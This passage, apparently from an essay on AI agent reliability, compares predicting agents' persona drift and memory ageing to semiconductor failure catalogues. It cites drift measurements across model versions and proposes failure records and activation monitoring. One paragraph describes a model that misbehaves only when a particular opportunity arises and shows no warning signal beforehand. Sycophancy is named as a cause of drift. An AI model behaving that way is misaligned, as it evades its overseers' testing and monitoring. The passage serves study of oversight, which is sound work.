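One behaviour may also have several internal causes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews explanations for why models abandon an assigned role, including sycophancy and attention decay, in which the original instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. Testing each explanation requires a different stress, because a longer conversation should worsen attention decay, while sycophancy depends on what the user says. Ding and colleagues defined drift as the difference from a history of filler, so a tester who padded the context with filler would have missed the drift they measured. Their result concerns a model's default character, though, and filler might still weaken instructions for an assigned role.

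Evidence on whether an explanation of one model applies to others is mixed. Lu and colleagues looked for the main ways in which characters differ inside Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The leading difference was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On the third difference, Qwen and Llama were only moderately similar, and Gemma was unrelated to either. None of these models was among the most capable, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

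The amount of drift changes even between versions of one company's model. In Ding and colleagues' study, it rose from 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 1.20 for Opus 5, and fell from 0.49 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 0.01 for GPT-6. An engineer who expected the newer version to drift about as much as the older one would have been wrong about both companies.

The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only when it gets a particular opportunity. If its activations are ordinary until then, no quantity rises beforehand as a warning, so a tester has nothing to speed up. Lu and colleagues note that a model's weights may encode parts of its character that do not appear explicitly in its activations. Research on internals might one day find such a disposition by examining the weights. That would be a form of inspection, like X-raying a weld for a flaw, and it would not predict when the opportunity will come.

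### How semiconductor engineers worked from partial knowledge

These objections rule out predicting an agent's whole life, but partial knowledge can still be useful. The semiconductor industry has never had a single law for the life of a chip. JEDEC's catalogue treats each mechanism separately, so an engineer can use the entry on corrosion to make a claim about corrosion without making one about fatigue.

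For the refund agent, a comparable claim might be that if new customers keep arriving at the present rate, similar customers will not crowd the right one out of its search results within ten weeks. The claim would not cover company takeovers, but the company could use it to schedule a clean-up of the agent's records. Stored memory is a more promising first entry for a catalogue than the assistant axis, because testers can read it directly and trace an error to the stage that caused it, as Zhu and colleagues did with AgingBench.

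A catalogue would require much better records than researchers have now. Peck could pool 61 results because each came with a temperature, a humidity and how long the same product lasted under standard conditions. A useful record of an agent's failure would include the exact model and settings, how long the agent had run, a copy of its context and notes at the time of failure, and the established cause. The catalogue would also have to include runs that did not fail.

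Ding and colleagues collected their sessions from 29 donors who gave written consent, and removed personal details. This is a good example of how to share such data, but the collection is small and was not meant to catalogue failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions, gathering 60 cases would take about 600,000 sessions. Only companies that run agents on a large scale have that many, and for most commercial models only the developer can read the activations. Lu and colleagues suggest monitoring a model's position on the assistant axis while it is in use. Storing that position as one number per reply would add little to the size of the records.

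Models may change too quickly for anyone to fill such a catalogue. Ding and colleagues had to extend their study in September 2026 to cover newer models, and found Opus 5 and GPT-6 very different from their predecessors. But new measurements are cheap. One of the study's experiments took 1,440 answers and cost about $51. A mechanism may also stay the same when its constants change, as aluminium corrosion did when the epoxy changed. Lu and colleagues found signs of the assistant axis even in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Developers might therefore keep a list of mechanisms and remeasure the constants for each version.

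Checking a rate law near use conditions is also easier for some agents than for a satellite. At 20 emails a day, the refund agent would handle 7,300 in a year. A tester could send that many in about five days, at one a minute, without making any of them harder. This would directly measure any ageing that depends only on the number of emails, so no rate law would be needed. The tester would still have to write emails that resemble next year's, and the test would miss anything that depends on the calendar, such as the expiring password.
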